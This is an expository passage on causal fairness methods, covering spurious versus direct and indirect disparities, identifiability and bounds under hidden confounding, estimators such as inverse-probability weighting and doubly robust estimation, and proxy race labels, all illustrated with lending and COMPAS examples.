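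Plečko and Bareinboim object that closure rules out spurious variation by assumption. Closure requires the analyst to measure every ancestor of the attribute, which they regard as unrealistic. In the COMPAS data, for instance, race is associated with age and sex, but the dataset doesn't contain whatever produced these associations. A two-headed arrow lets the analyst include the associations in the causal diagram without specifying what produced them.

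They are right that few datasets could meet the requirement. But the idea behind closure has some merit because it makes the analyst ask what produces the association shown by the two-headed arrow, and the case for calling redlining unfair depends on the answer.

Plečko and Bareinboim make two further criticisms of counterfactual fairness. First, direct and indirect effects can cancel, so the company that paid men extra while women performed better is counterfactually fair. Second, it is usually impossible to tell from data whether the criterion holds, even when the causal diagram is known. To show this, they change the salary example so that the same personal factor that improves a woman's performance worsens a man's. The observed data and the diagram stay the same, but almost everyone's salary would be different if they belonged to the other sex.

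### Objections to intervening on race or sex

All these measures treat race or sex as one variable and the things associated with it as separate variables. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject this separation in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal model is modular, meaning that we can change one of its equations and leave the others as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex isn't modular in this way, because many of its supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. For example, the expectation that women will choose certain subjects is part of the social meaning of being a woman. If they are right, we couldn't change sex while keeping its social meaning fixed.

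Hellman describes Hu's similar view about race. On this view, some of the traits that machine learning finds to be correlated with being Black are part of what being Black socially consists in. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is one of these traits, then neighbourhood is neither a confounder nor a mediator. An analyst could still put it into the formula for the spurious effect and get 25 points, but would be wrong to describe those points as disparity unrelated to an effect of race.

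One reply is to intervene on something other than the attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish the attribute from proxies such as names partly for this reason. For the spurious effect, the corresponding intervention is the housing policy mentioned earlier, which gives both groups the same mix of neighbourhoods. This avoids the strangest part of the counterfactual but may not answer the whole objection, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could ask whether race would still mean the same thing in a city without segregation.

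Hellman's reply is more practical. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, we should treat the refusal as discrimination against disabled people, whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or a part of it. She concedes that this won't settle every case, because some features that partly constitute a group may not count as proxies.

The objection matters more for some confounders than for others. When the attribute is race, it is a serious problem for neighbourhood but much less of one for age, since being 40 years old is not part of what it means to be White.

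### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where someone treats people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Plečko and Bareinboim map disparate treatment onto the direct effect, and disparate impact onto the indirect and spurious effects. The analyst specifies which variables count as a business necessity, which in the simplest version can be the confounders, the mediators, both or neither. If a court accepts the use of the confounders as a business necessity, the spurious effect no longer counts as evidence of unlawful disparate impact.

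This version is too coarse for many cases, since a court might accept age but not neighbourhood, and both are confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim handle finer distinctions separately. Another difficulty is that the spurious effect includes influence that passes through mediators. If a lender looks only at income, which a court accepts as necessary, its decisions can still show a large spurious effect when neighbourhood affects income.

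The mapping also leaves out intention. In the Massachusetts case, the Supreme Court held that the preference for veterans would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. By the same reasoning, officials who choose zip codes to exclude Black applicants engage in disparate treatment, even though no direct path runs from race to the decision. A July 2025 memorandum from the US Attorney General, which Hellman quotes, applies this idea to recipients of federal funds. According to the memorandum, neutral criteria that function as proxies are unlawful if someone designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics.

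When there is no such intention, a complaint about spurious disparity depends on disparate-impact law, which the federal government has largely stopped enforcing. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its credit rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds.

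But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, and workers can sue under it without the government's help. They may also be able to bring cases that the government would have declined even before the order. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy, as Tschantz describes it, was to act only if the final decisions showed a disparity. Under this policy, the commission would not have acted against the startup that hired male and female accountants at the same rate, even though the startup's test put the younger female candidates at a disadvantage.

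Plečko and Bareinboim, citing a 2015 Supreme Court case, say that plaintiffs must show a strong causal connection between the practice and the disparity. A spurious disparity can meet this requirement. In the lender's case, the use of neighbourhood causes the 25-point difference, even though race does not.

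## When the spurious effect can be computed from observational data

Each gap subtracts an interventional rate from an observed one. The observed rate $P(y \mid x)$ is just a group average, and apart from sampling error, the lender's records settle it. The difficulty lies in the interventional rate, and even there only one part is unknown. With two groups,

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) + P(x')\,P(y_x \mid x').$$

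We can compute the first term from the records, but not the last factor, which is the approval rate that members of the other group would have had with the value $x$. For the lender with two neighbourhoods, $P(y \mid do(x_1))$ is therefore 0.42 plus 40% of an unknown rate.

Medical researchers can get around this problem by assigning the treatment at random, but no experiment can assign people a race or a sex.

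### What audit studies vary

Researchers can, however, randomise the description of a person. In an audit study, they send fictitious applications that differ in the protected attribute and record how employers or lenders respond. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues use data from an audit study of age by Neumark, Burn and Button, who sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The invented applicants had comparable skills and experience but were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Callback rates were 18% lower for the middle group than for the youngest and 35% lower for the oldest.

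This is strong evidence that employers respond to age, but it does not give $P(y \mid do(x))$, because the résumés hold the mediators fixed. An audit of a lender would compare applicants with the same income, which gives the direct effect of group membership and leaves out any effect through income. To include that effect, the researchers would have to give the fictitious members of each group the incomes that real applicants would have had as members of that group, and those incomes are as unknown as the approval rates.

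The researchers also choose the mix of applications, which affects the approval rates they measure. The lender with two neighbourhoods has no mediators, so an audit could in principle find its interventional rates. If 60% of the fictitious applicants in each group had addresses in good neighbourhoods, as in the real pool, the measured rates would be 60% and 50%, which are the correct interventional rates. If only half had such addresses, the measured rates would be 55% and 45%.

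The spurious effect is zero by design in the audit data, because age is unrelated to everything else on the résumé. Speaking Spanish improved an applicant's chances of a callback, but it was equally common at every age. If it were more common among younger people in a real applicant pool, it could contribute to the disparity there, and the audit would not detect this. When Sariola and colleagues put selection bias back into the data, they found that a classifier could appear to discriminate against younger applicants when it actually discriminated against older ones.

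### What the standard fairness model assumes

Without an experiment, the spurious effect has to come from records combined with causal assumptions. Plečko and Bareinboim call a quantity identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observed distribution also agree on that quantity. They prove that the gaps are identifiable under the standard fairness model, and the spurious effect is then identifiable too. The proof first splits the interventional rate by confounder value. It then replaces $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ with $P(y \mid x, z)$, and $P(z \mid do(x))$ with $P(z)$, which gives the adjustment formula. These replacements rely on three assumptions:

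- The attribute affects none of the confounders. Setting $X$ then leaves their distribution unchanged, so $P(z \mid do(x))$ equals $P(z)$.
- The data include every confounder. Among people with the same $z$, observing $x$ and setting $x$ then give the same outcome rate.
- Each group occurs at every value of $z$. Otherwise there is no rate $P(y \mid x, z)$ to put into the formula.

An analyst can check the third assumption by counting records. If 5% of all applicants live in a district with no members of the first group, the records contain no approval rate for first-group members there, and $P(y \mid do(x_1))$ is known only to within 5 percentage points. The first two assumptions concern how the data were generated, and the data generally can't confirm them.

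The analyst does not need to know how the confounders affect one another, or how the mediators do. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the measures stay the same whichever way the arrows inside $Z$ or inside $W$ point. Suppose $Z$ consists of age and neighbourhood. The formula treats each combination of the two as one value of $z$ and compares the groups within it, so the answer is the same whether people move to better neighbourhoods as they get older or age and neighbourhood are unrelated. The formula for the spurious effect doesn't use the mediators, so they don't have to be in the dataset.

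This reduces the work for the analyst, who still has to decide which variables belong in $Z$ and which in $W$. That decision caused the trouble in the census example.

### Which hidden causes matter

The standard fairness model already allows an unexplained association between the attribute and the confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim go through the five other places where a hidden common cause could lie:

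| Hidden common cause of | Is the spurious effect still identifiable? |
|---|---|
| Mediators and outcome | Yes, by the same formula |
| Confounders and outcome | Only if a more detailed diagram of $Z$ helps |
| Attribute and mediators | Only if a more detailed diagram of $W$ helps |
| Confounders and mediators | Only if more detail about both helps |
| Attribute and outcome | No |

If an unrecorded trait such as diligence raises both income and the chance of approval, the direct effect is hard to separate from the indirect one. As the first row shows, their sum and the spurious effect can still be computed.

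The second row is more surprising because the hidden cause can bias the comparison even when it is unrelated to group membership. Suppose parents' wealth is missing from the data and has the same distribution in both groups. It helps people live in good neighbourhoods and get loans. Members of the second group face other barriers to living in a good neighbourhood, so those who do live there probably had richer parents than their first-group neighbours. An analyst who compares the two groups within the neighbourhood is then comparing people with different family wealth.

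More detail about the confounders can help if the hidden cause affects only some of them. For example, if group membership is associated only with age, and the hidden cause, parents' wealth, affects only neighbourhood and approval, the spurious effect can still be computed by adjusting for age and neighbourhood together. More detail about $Z$ or $W$ doesn't help when an unmeasured variable affects both the attribute and the outcome.

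### The same records from three different lenders

To see what goes wrong, suppose someone deletes the neighbourhood column from the lender's file. For every 100 applicants, the file now shows 42 approvals and 18 refusals in the first group, and 14 approvals and 26 refusals in the second. The approval rates are still 0.70 and 0.35. These three lenders, with the same applicants living in the same places, would all produce this file:

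| Approval rule | $P(y \mid do(x_1))$ | $P(y \mid do(x_0))$ | Total effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 + 0.1X + 0.5Z$ | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| $0.35 + 0.35X$ | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| $0.14 + 0.7Z$ | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.35 |

The first row shows the original lender. The second lender decides by group alone, and the third ignores group. All three models allow the same hidden common cause and imply the same probability for every combination of group and decision, but their spurious effects differ. The spurious effect is therefore not identifiable when $Z$ is hidden, and a million more records without the neighbourhood column would not change that. A few thousand records with the column would help tell the lenders apart, because they approve 80%, 70% and 84% of first-group applicants from good neighbourhoods.

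### Bounds that need no causal assumptions

The file still rules out some values. An approval rate must lie between 0 and 1, and this applies to the unknown rate $P(y_x \mid x')$ as well. Putting these two extremes into the equation at the start of the section gives

$$P(y, x) \;\le\; P(y \mid do(x)) \;\le\; P(y, x) + 1 - P(x),$$

where $P(y, x)$ is the share of all applicants who belong to group $x$ and get approval. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. For the lender, they are

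- $0.42 \le P(y \mid do(x_1)) \le 0.82$
- $0.14 \le P(y \mid do(x_0)) \le 0.74$

The total effect is therefore between 0.42 − 0.74 = −0.32 and 0.82 − 0.14 = 0.68. The spurious effect is the observed disparity of 0.35 minus the total effect, so it is between −0.33 and 0.67.

The extreme values imply strange lending decisions. The data don't rule out 0.67, for example, even though the lender would then refuse everyone in the second group if they belonged to the first, and approve everyone in the first group if they belonged to the second.

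These bounds are always 100 points apart, because the uncertainty about each interventional rate equals the other group's share of the pool, and the shares add up to 1. They also always include zero, because any pair of approval rates could come from a lender that decides by group alone. So without further assumptions, an analyst can never determine even the sign of a spurious effect.

Weak assumptions can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the analyst believes that having $x_1$ instead of $x_0$ would not lower either group's approval rate, and that the first group would do at least as well as the second if both had the same attribute value. Then the second group's rate with $x_1$ and the first group's rate with $x_0$ must both be between 0.35 and 0.70, so $P(y \mid do(x_1))$ is between 0.56 and 0.70 and $P(y \mid do(x_0))$ is between 0.35 and 0.56. The spurious effect is therefore between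 0 and 0.35, but the assumptions determine its sign, not the data.

### Limiting the strength of a hidden confounder

Another approach assumes that hidden confounders exist but have limited strength. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, do this for the counterfactual direct, indirect and spurious effects. They allow hidden factors that link the attribute to the outcome, to the mediators and to the measured confounders, but exclude hidden causes shared by the mediators and the outcome.

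A number $\Gamma$ of at least 1 limits the strength of hidden confounding. For a two-valued attribute, we assume that among people with the same measured confounders, also learning the hidden factor raises or lowers the odds of belonging to the first group by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma = 1$, the hidden factor is unrelated to group membership and causes no confounding. As $\Gamma$ grows without limit, we return to the bounds above.

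We can apply this to the lender with the missing neighbourhood column. The interventional rate for the first group is a reweighted version of its observed rate, with weights that make the group's hidden factors match those of the whole pool. If a group's share of the pool is $p$, each member's weight must lie between

$$p + \frac{1-p}{\Gamma} \quad \text{and} \quad p + (1-p)\,\Gamma.$$

For the first group and $\Gamma = 2$, these limits are 0.8 and 1.4. The lender refuses 30% of this group. Giving the refused applicants the smallest weight produces the highest possible rate, 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76. Giving them the largest weight produces the lowest, 1 − 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.58. The same reasoning for the second group gives the rest of the table:

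| Limit on $\Gamma$ | $P(y \mid do(x_1))$ | $P(y \mid do(x_0))$ | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.76 | 0.245 to 0.545 | −0.165 to 0.315 |
| 3.5 | 0.50 to 0.79 | 0.20 to 0.63 | −0.24 to 0.48 |
| None | 0.42 to 0.82 | 0.14 to 0.74 | −0.33 to 0.67 |

The right value of $\Gamma$ depends on how much the hidden neighbourhood changes the odds of belonging to the first group. These odds are 1.5 (60 to 40) in the whole pool, 4 in good neighbourhoods and about 0.43 in the others, so the neighbourhood changes them by a factor of up to 3.5. An analyst without the neighbourhood column cannot calculate this factor. Schröder and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to choose $\Gamma$, for example by arguing that the hidden variable is no stronger than some measured one.

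They also suggest raising $\Gamma$ until the bounds first include a value of interest. The bounds on the lender's total effect stay above zero until $\Gamma$ reaches about 2.2. An analyst could report that only a hidden factor stronger than that could explain the whole disparity. This is useful, though the actual hidden factor in this example is stronger.

Schröder and colleagues use the counterfactual version of the spurious effect, so they first rewrite it in terms of an observed rate and an interventional rate, then bound the interventional rate. An appendix extends the method to the total effect. Subtracting the bounds on the total effect from the observed disparity would give bounds on the version of the spurious effect calculated from gaps.

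In tests on simulated datasets of 20,000 records each, the method's bounds contained the true effects whenever $\Gamma$ was large enough, while estimates that assumed no hidden confounding were inaccurate. In one setting, for a predictor trained without a fairness constraint, the spurious effect was between −2 and 1 points, the indirect effect between −25 and −14, and the direct effect between 6 and 14.

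The simulation may be an easier test than it looks. The "confounding level" runs from 1 to 4, but this number is the average of the hidden factor. As described, the factor's standard deviation stays at about 0.14, so it varies too little from person to person to cause much confounding.

Schröder and colleagues also used the bounds to train predictors whose worst-case effects are small. This can greatly reduce accuracy. At confounding level 3, accuracy measured by the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.80 to 0.52. Guessing scores 0.5.

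The real-data experiment used a US survey of prison inmates to predict drug offenders' sentences, with race as the attribute and criminal history as a mediator. It treated citizenship and family members' imprisonment as unobserved. An ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-White offenders, while a model trained with $\Gamma = 2$ predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the result doesn't show whether $\Gamma = 2$ was large enough.

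### Sampling the models that fit the data

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does not assume a limit on the strength of confounding. The analyst supplies a causal diagram that shows where hidden causes may lie, and a computer searches for models that fit both the diagram and the data. The search is feasible when the measured variables have finitely many values, because hidden causes with finitely many values are then enough to reproduce both the data and the fairness measure. For example, a hidden cause that affects four yes-or-no variables needs at most 17 values.

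The algorithm repeatedly draws a distribution for the hidden causes and a set of equations that reproduce the records. It calculates the spurious effect in each resulting model and reports the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values.

The paper then analyses the COMPAS risk scores, with a score above 5 out of 10 as the outcome. All variables have two values, so race is African-American or other, and age is under or over 30. The paper takes part of the causal diagram from an algorithm that looks for patterns of independence in the data, and the rest from background knowledge. It again uses the counterfactual version of the spurious effect:

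| Attribute | Observed disparity | 95% interval for the spurious effect |
|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American minus other) | 25.4 points | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Age (over 30 minus under 30) | −20.2 points | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Sex (male minus female) | 6.3 points | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The paper's diagram contains no causal path from race to the score, either direct or through prior offences. The total effect of race is therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect must equal the observed disparity. The paper reports this spurious effect as significant, but the narrow interval reflects how well the sampled models match the observed rates and provides no evidence that the disparity is spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim, using data from the same source, treat prior offences as a mediator, which seems more plausible if policing differs by race.

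The diagrams for age and sex contain causal paths, and the intervals are so wide that the spurious effect could be positive or negative. The interval for age spans 58 points, down from 100 without assumptions, but it is still too wide to support a conclusion.

Unlike a bound, such a 95% interval can exclude the true spurious effect even with an unlimited dataset. The three lenders above fit the same file equally well, so how often a sampler draws a model like the first rather than the second depends on the starting assumptions about which models are common, and more records would not change this. An analyst who wants protection against the worst case should use the smallest and largest values found, as the paper suggests, and accept a wider range.

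### Auditing a model with a known formula

So far the outcome has been a past decision, made by people who may have reacted to things that aren't in the file. For example, a loan officer may have noticed an applicant's accent or known the family. If the outcome is the output of a model, and the auditor has its formula and all its inputs, hidden factors can affect the output only through those inputs.

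When a model uses only the attribute and the confounders, an auditor can compute the spurious effect by running the model on the recorded applications. Suppose the lender's rule $0.2 + 0.1X + 0.5Z$ is a computer program. The auditor runs it twice on every application, once with $X$ set to 1 and once with $X$ set to 0. The average approval probabilities are 0.60 and 0.50, and the spurious effect is 0.25. The auditor still has to assume that group membership doesn't affect neighbourhood, but doesn't have to assume anything about hidden causes. The groups don't have to overlap either, because the program also returns a probability for combinations of $X$ and $Z$ that never occur in the records.

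The difficulty returns when there are mediators. For example, a program might look only at income and approve an application with probability $0.3 + 0.5W$, where $W$ is 1 for high earners and 0 for everyone else. As before, 60% of applicants belong to the first group. High earners make up 80% of that group and 30% of the second, so the approval rates are 70% and 45%. Changing the group on an application doesn't change its probability of approval, so the auditor can conclude that the direct effect is zero. But to calculate the total effect, the auditor needs to know how applicants' incomes would change if their group changed.

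Two explanations of the income difference fit the records equally well:

- Employers pay the groups differently. The entire 25-point disparity is then an indirect effect, and the spurious effect is zero.
- Something unmeasured, such as the region where people's parents settled, is associated with group membership and affects income. Setting the group would then leave incomes unchanged, and all 25 points would be spurious.

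The formula narrows the range for the spurious effect from 100 points wide to 50, because it gives income a weight of 0.5. The assumption-free bounds, applied to income instead of approval, put the share of high earners between 0.48 and 0.88 under $do(x_1)$ and between 0.12 and 0.72 under $do(x_0)$. The program converts each point of difference in that share into half a point of approval. The total effect is therefore between −0.12 and 0.38, and the spurious effect between −0.13 and 0.37. With a weight of 0.1, the range would be 10 points wide.

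Schröder and colleagues use the same advantage when they train their predictors. They replace the unknown outcome rates with the model's own output, so they only have to bound the mediators.

An auditor can do this only with access to the model. The COMPAS formula is secret, so outside researchers have to treat its scores much like human decisions. Even with the formula, an auditor knows only what the model does. If a loan officer can overrule the model, and the question is who finally gets the loan, the officer's unrecorded reasons may again cause confounding.

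## Estimating the spurious effect and dividing it among confounders

If the causal assumptions hold, an analyst can estimate both gaps from the records. Most of the work is estimating the interventional rate $P(y \mid do(x))$, for which there are three standard methods.

### Three estimators of the interventional rate

Take 1,000 applicants to the lender with two neighbourhoods, in exactly the proportions used earlier:

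| Group | Good neighbourhood | Other neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 480 applicants, 384 approved | 120 applicants, 36 approved |
| $x_0$ | 120 applicants, 84 approved | 280 applicants, 56 approved |

Outcome regression fits a model $\hat\mu_x(z)$ of the outcome rate in group $x$ at each confounder value $z$. It then averages the model's predictions over everyone in the file, whatever their group:

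$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat\mu_x(Z_i).$$

For $x_1$, the model predicts 80% for the 600 applicants from good neighbourhoods and 30% for the other 400, which averages to 60%.

Inverse-probability weighting models group membership instead. Let $\hat e_x(z)$, the propensity score, be the estimated share of people with confounder value $z$ who belong to group $x$. Each member of the group counts $1/\hat e_x$ times:

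$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[X_i = x]\, Y_i / \hat e_x(Z_i)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[X_i = x] / \hat e_x(Z_i)}.$$

The first group makes up 80% of applicants from good neighbourhoods, so each of its members there counts as 1.25 people. It makes up 30% of applicants from elsewhere, so each member there counts as 3.33. The group's 384 approvals in good neighbourhoods become 480 and its 36 approvals elsewhere become 120, for a total of 600 in a weighted pool of 1,000. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) calls this version, which divides by the total weight, the Hájek estimator.

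The doubly robust estimator combines the two models:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu_x(Z_i) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[X_i = x]}{\hat e_x(Z_i)}\,\bigl(Y_i - \hat\mu_x(Z_i)\bigr)\right].$$

The second term measures the outcome model's errors for actual members of group $x$ and scales them up to the whole pool. Suppose the outcome model ignores neighbourhood and predicts 70% for everyone in the first group. Outcome regression then gives 70%, and the gap disappears. But in good neighbourhoods the model predicts 336 approvals when there are 384, and the weights scale this error of 48 up to 60. In the other neighbourhoods it predicts 84 when there are 36, and the error of −48 becomes −160. The total correction of −100 approvals per 1,000 applicants brings the estimate back to 60%.

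Double robustness also protects the estimate if the outcome model is right but the propensity model wrongly gives 60% everywhere. The errors within each neighbourhood add up to zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both models ignore neighbourhood, the estimate is 70%. *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (2026) states the assumptions behind all three estimators, including that there is no unmeasured confounding. Double robustness therefore can't correct for neighbourhood if the data don't record it.

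Papers on treatment effects usually combine the two groups in one formula that estimates the total effect, as *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) does. Subtracting this estimate from the observed disparity gives the spurious effect, but an analyst needs both interventional rates to report each group's gap separately.

### The error in a gap

Subtracting the estimated interventional rates from the group averages gives the familiar gaps of +10 and −15 points. With only 1,000 applicants, these gaps are uncertain, and their uncertainty depends on how the errors in the two rates move together:

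$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

For the first group, the observed rate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points and the interventional rate about 2.1. The 95% margin of error for the gap between them is ±2.2 points. It would be ±5.6 if the errors were independent, but both estimates use the same 600 decisions. If the lender happened to approve a few more of these people than usual, both rates would rise and their difference would hardly change.

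For the spurious effect, by contrast, treating the two gaps as independent makes the margin too small, at ±4.0 points instead of the correct ±4.3.

With the bootstrap, the analyst doesn't have to work out these covariances. The analyst draws 1,000 records from the file with replacement, refits the models, recalculates both rates and the gap, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval. Plečko and Bareinboim used bootstrap samples for their COMPAS intervals. *Outcome-Assisted Multiple Imputation of Missing Treatments* (2025) lists other options, such as normal approximations. All of these intervals cover only sampling error, so if the diagram is wrong, an interval can be narrow but centred on the wrong number.

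### When one group is almost absent

A larger file might have 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 live in a neighbourhood with only ten members of the first group. The group's share there is 1%, so each of the ten gets a weight of 100. A different decision on one of them would move the estimate of $P(y \mid do(x_1))$ by one percentage point. If each had a 50% chance of approval, random variation in these ten decisions would give the estimate a standard error of 1.6 points. If 500 of the 1,000 residents belonged to the first group, each would have a weight of 2, and the standard error from this neighbourhood would be 0.2 points.

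*Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (2020) warns that extreme weights often make estimates biased as well as unstable. It lists small samples and badly specified propensity models among the causes.

Outcome regression uses no weights that could become very large, but it is still limited by the small sample. With data on only ten people, its estimate depends mostly on the first group's approval rates in other neighbourhoods. That estimate may look stable only because the model assumes that the neighbourhoods are alike.

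One remedy for poor overlap is to change the population being compared. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, favour overlap weights and two similar schemes in this case. An overlap weight is a person's estimated probability of belonging to the other group. The ten residents in the example get 0.99 each and the other 990 get 0.01 each, so each group has a total weight of 9.9. In a neighbourhood with 500 people from each group, each group's total would be 250, so the unbalanced neighbourhood has almost no influence on the comparison.

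Overlap weights give a more stable estimate, but of a different quantity. For the lender that adds 50 points for a good neighbourhood in the first group and 30 in the second, they change the total effect from 22 points to 20.7 and the remainder from 19 to 20.3. The case for this change is also weaker in fairness studies than in medicine. When doctors give almost all patients of some type the same treatment, they often already have strong evidence for it, so there is less need to estimate its effect in those patients. But one group may be almost absent from a neighbourhood because of housing discrimination, and a study of redlining especially needs to include such neighbourhoods.

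### Many confounders

With one two-valued confounder, the analyst can calculate a separate approval rate in each cell of the table. Ten such confounders have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so most cells are empty in any realistic dataset. The analyst then has to use a model, such as a logistic regression or a random forest, to estimate approval rates using data from similar people.

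Adjusting for more confounders also makes overlap worse. Leaving one out risks bias, but each one added makes group membership easier to predict, which pushes propensity scores towards 0 and 1. In the extreme case, a single confounder reveals the group: if a language model can tell from an applicant's personal essay whether the writer is a man or a woman, treating the essay as a confounder leaves no comparable men and women.

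Software can hide this. Berarducci and colleagues fit their model with Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary record for every possible value of a variable. Three approvals out of three become four out of five, or 80%, and a cell with no records gets a rate of 50%. The formula therefore always returns a number, even when there are no data to support it.

Flexible models can also fit the noise in their training data. Cross-fitting reduces this risk by splitting the data, fitting the models on one part and predicting only on the rest, then swapping the parts.

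### Missing and misrecorded group labels

The US tax authority doesn't record taxpayers' race, and most companies don't record their customers' race. A common substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Using BISG is a particular problem when estimating the spurious effect, because address may itself be a confounder.

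Suppose the lender's file has no group column and the analyst imputes group from neighbourhood alone. Everyone in a good neighbourhood then has an 80% probability of belonging to the first group, and everyone else has 30%. The lender approves 78% of applicants from good neighbourhoods and 23% of the rest. There are several ways to go on:

| Method | Disparity | Total effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
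| True group labels | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| Weight each person by their group probabilities | 27.5 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Assign each person to their more likely group | 55 | not computable | not computable |

In the second row, the total effect is zero because everyone in a neighbourhood has the same group probability, which hides any difference in treatment between neighbours. The imputation has turned the lender's preference for the first group into a spurious effect. In the third row, group and neighbourhood are the same variable, so there is no overlap. Adding surnames would help only as far as they distinguish neighbours from each other.

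Inflation like that in the 55-point figure also occurs in real data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes two mortgage studies in which regressions using BISG-imputed race tended to overestimate disparities compared with the same regressions using self-reported race.

A small labelled sample can improve matters. In 2024, Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, compared two estimators of the observed disparity. One weights people by their group probability $b$, as in the second row of the table. The other is the slope from a regression of the outcome on $b$. In large samples,

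$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{weighted estimate} &= D - \frac{E[\text{Cov}(Y, X \mid b)]}{\text{Var}(X)}, \\
\text{regression slope} &= D + \frac{E[\text{Cov}(Y, b \mid X)]}{\text{Var}(b)},
\end{aligned}
$$

where $D$ is the true disparity. If both covariances have the same sign, $D$ lies between the two estimates, and the analyst can check the signs in the labelled sample. For the lender, the estimates are 27.5 and 110 points. The true value is indeed in between, but the upper limit is useless because neighbourhood is a poor guide to group and a strong influence on approval. With voter records and the COMPAS data, their bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods. These are bounds on the observed disparity, however, and they don't show how much of it is spurious.

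Another approach uses the outcome to help fill in missing labels, as *Outcome-Assisted Multiple Imputation of Missing Treatments* does for medical treatments. In lending, this means using the loan decision to help guess an applicant's race. If the labelled records show that the lender treats neighbours of different races differently, a guess that ignores the decision erases this difference, as in the second row of the table.

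*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) handles data without group labels by clustering people on the other variables and treating the clusters as the groups. These clusters may correspond to wealth, for example, rather than race. One of the criteria for choosing among candidate groupings also favors groups with similar average outcomes. That may be reasonable for training a model, but an auditor who used it would be choosing labels that make the disparity look small.

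Group labels can also be wrong. If a clerk records the wrong group for a random 10% of the lender's applicants, the total effect appears to be 7 points instead of 10, and the spurious effect appears to be 21 points instead of 25. Random errors make both effects look smaller because they mix the groups.

### Dividing a gap among confounders

A gap may come from neighbourhood, age or both, and someone who wants to reduce it needs to know which. To divide the gap among confounders, the 2023 paper by Plečko and Bareinboim extends the procedure described earlier, in which we learn that someone belongs to group $x$ but don't update our beliefs about their neighbourhood. With several confounders, we can update our beliefs about some background causes and not others.

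Put the confounders in causal order $Z_1, \dots, Z_k$, so that each comes after its causes, and let $U_i$ be the background factor in the equation for $Z_i$. Write $P(y \mid x^{U_1,\dots,U_i})$ for the predicted outcome rate when we have observed $x$ but leave $U_1$ to $U_i$ as they are in the whole population. The part of the gap due to $U_i$ is

$$P(y \mid x^{U_1,\dots,U_{i-1}}) - P(y \mid x^{U_1,\dots,U_i}).$$

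The steps start at $P(y \mid x)$, where we update all of the confounders' causes, and end at $P(y \mid do(x))$, where we update none of them. The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts add up to the difference between these two probabilities.

If each confounder has its own independent background factor, the data determine every step:

$$P(y \mid x^{U_1,\dots,U_i}) = \sum_{z_1,\dots,z_i} P(y \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_i)\,P(z_1,\dots,z_i).$$

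This is the adjustment formula with only the first $i$ confounders. The analyst adjusts for the first confounder, then for the first two, and so on, and records how much the rate changes each time.

Plečko and Bareinboim's example has two binary confounders, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Half of the population has $Z_1 = 1$. The probability that $Z_2 = 1$ is $0.4 + 0.2Z_1$, and the probability that $X = 1$ is $0.3 + 0.2Z_1 + 0.2Z_2$. The outcome $Y = X + Z_1 + Z_2$ ranges from 0 to 3, so we compare averages instead of rates.

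| $Z_1$ | $Z_2$ | Share of population | Chance that $X=1$ | Share with these values and $X=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

Half of the population has $X=1$. Among them, 0.31/0.50 = 62% have $Z_1=1$ and 62% have $Z_2=1$, so the observed average is 1 + 0.62 + 0.62 = 2.24. In the whole population, each confounder equals 1 for half of the people, so the interventional average is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is 0.24 lower than the observed average.

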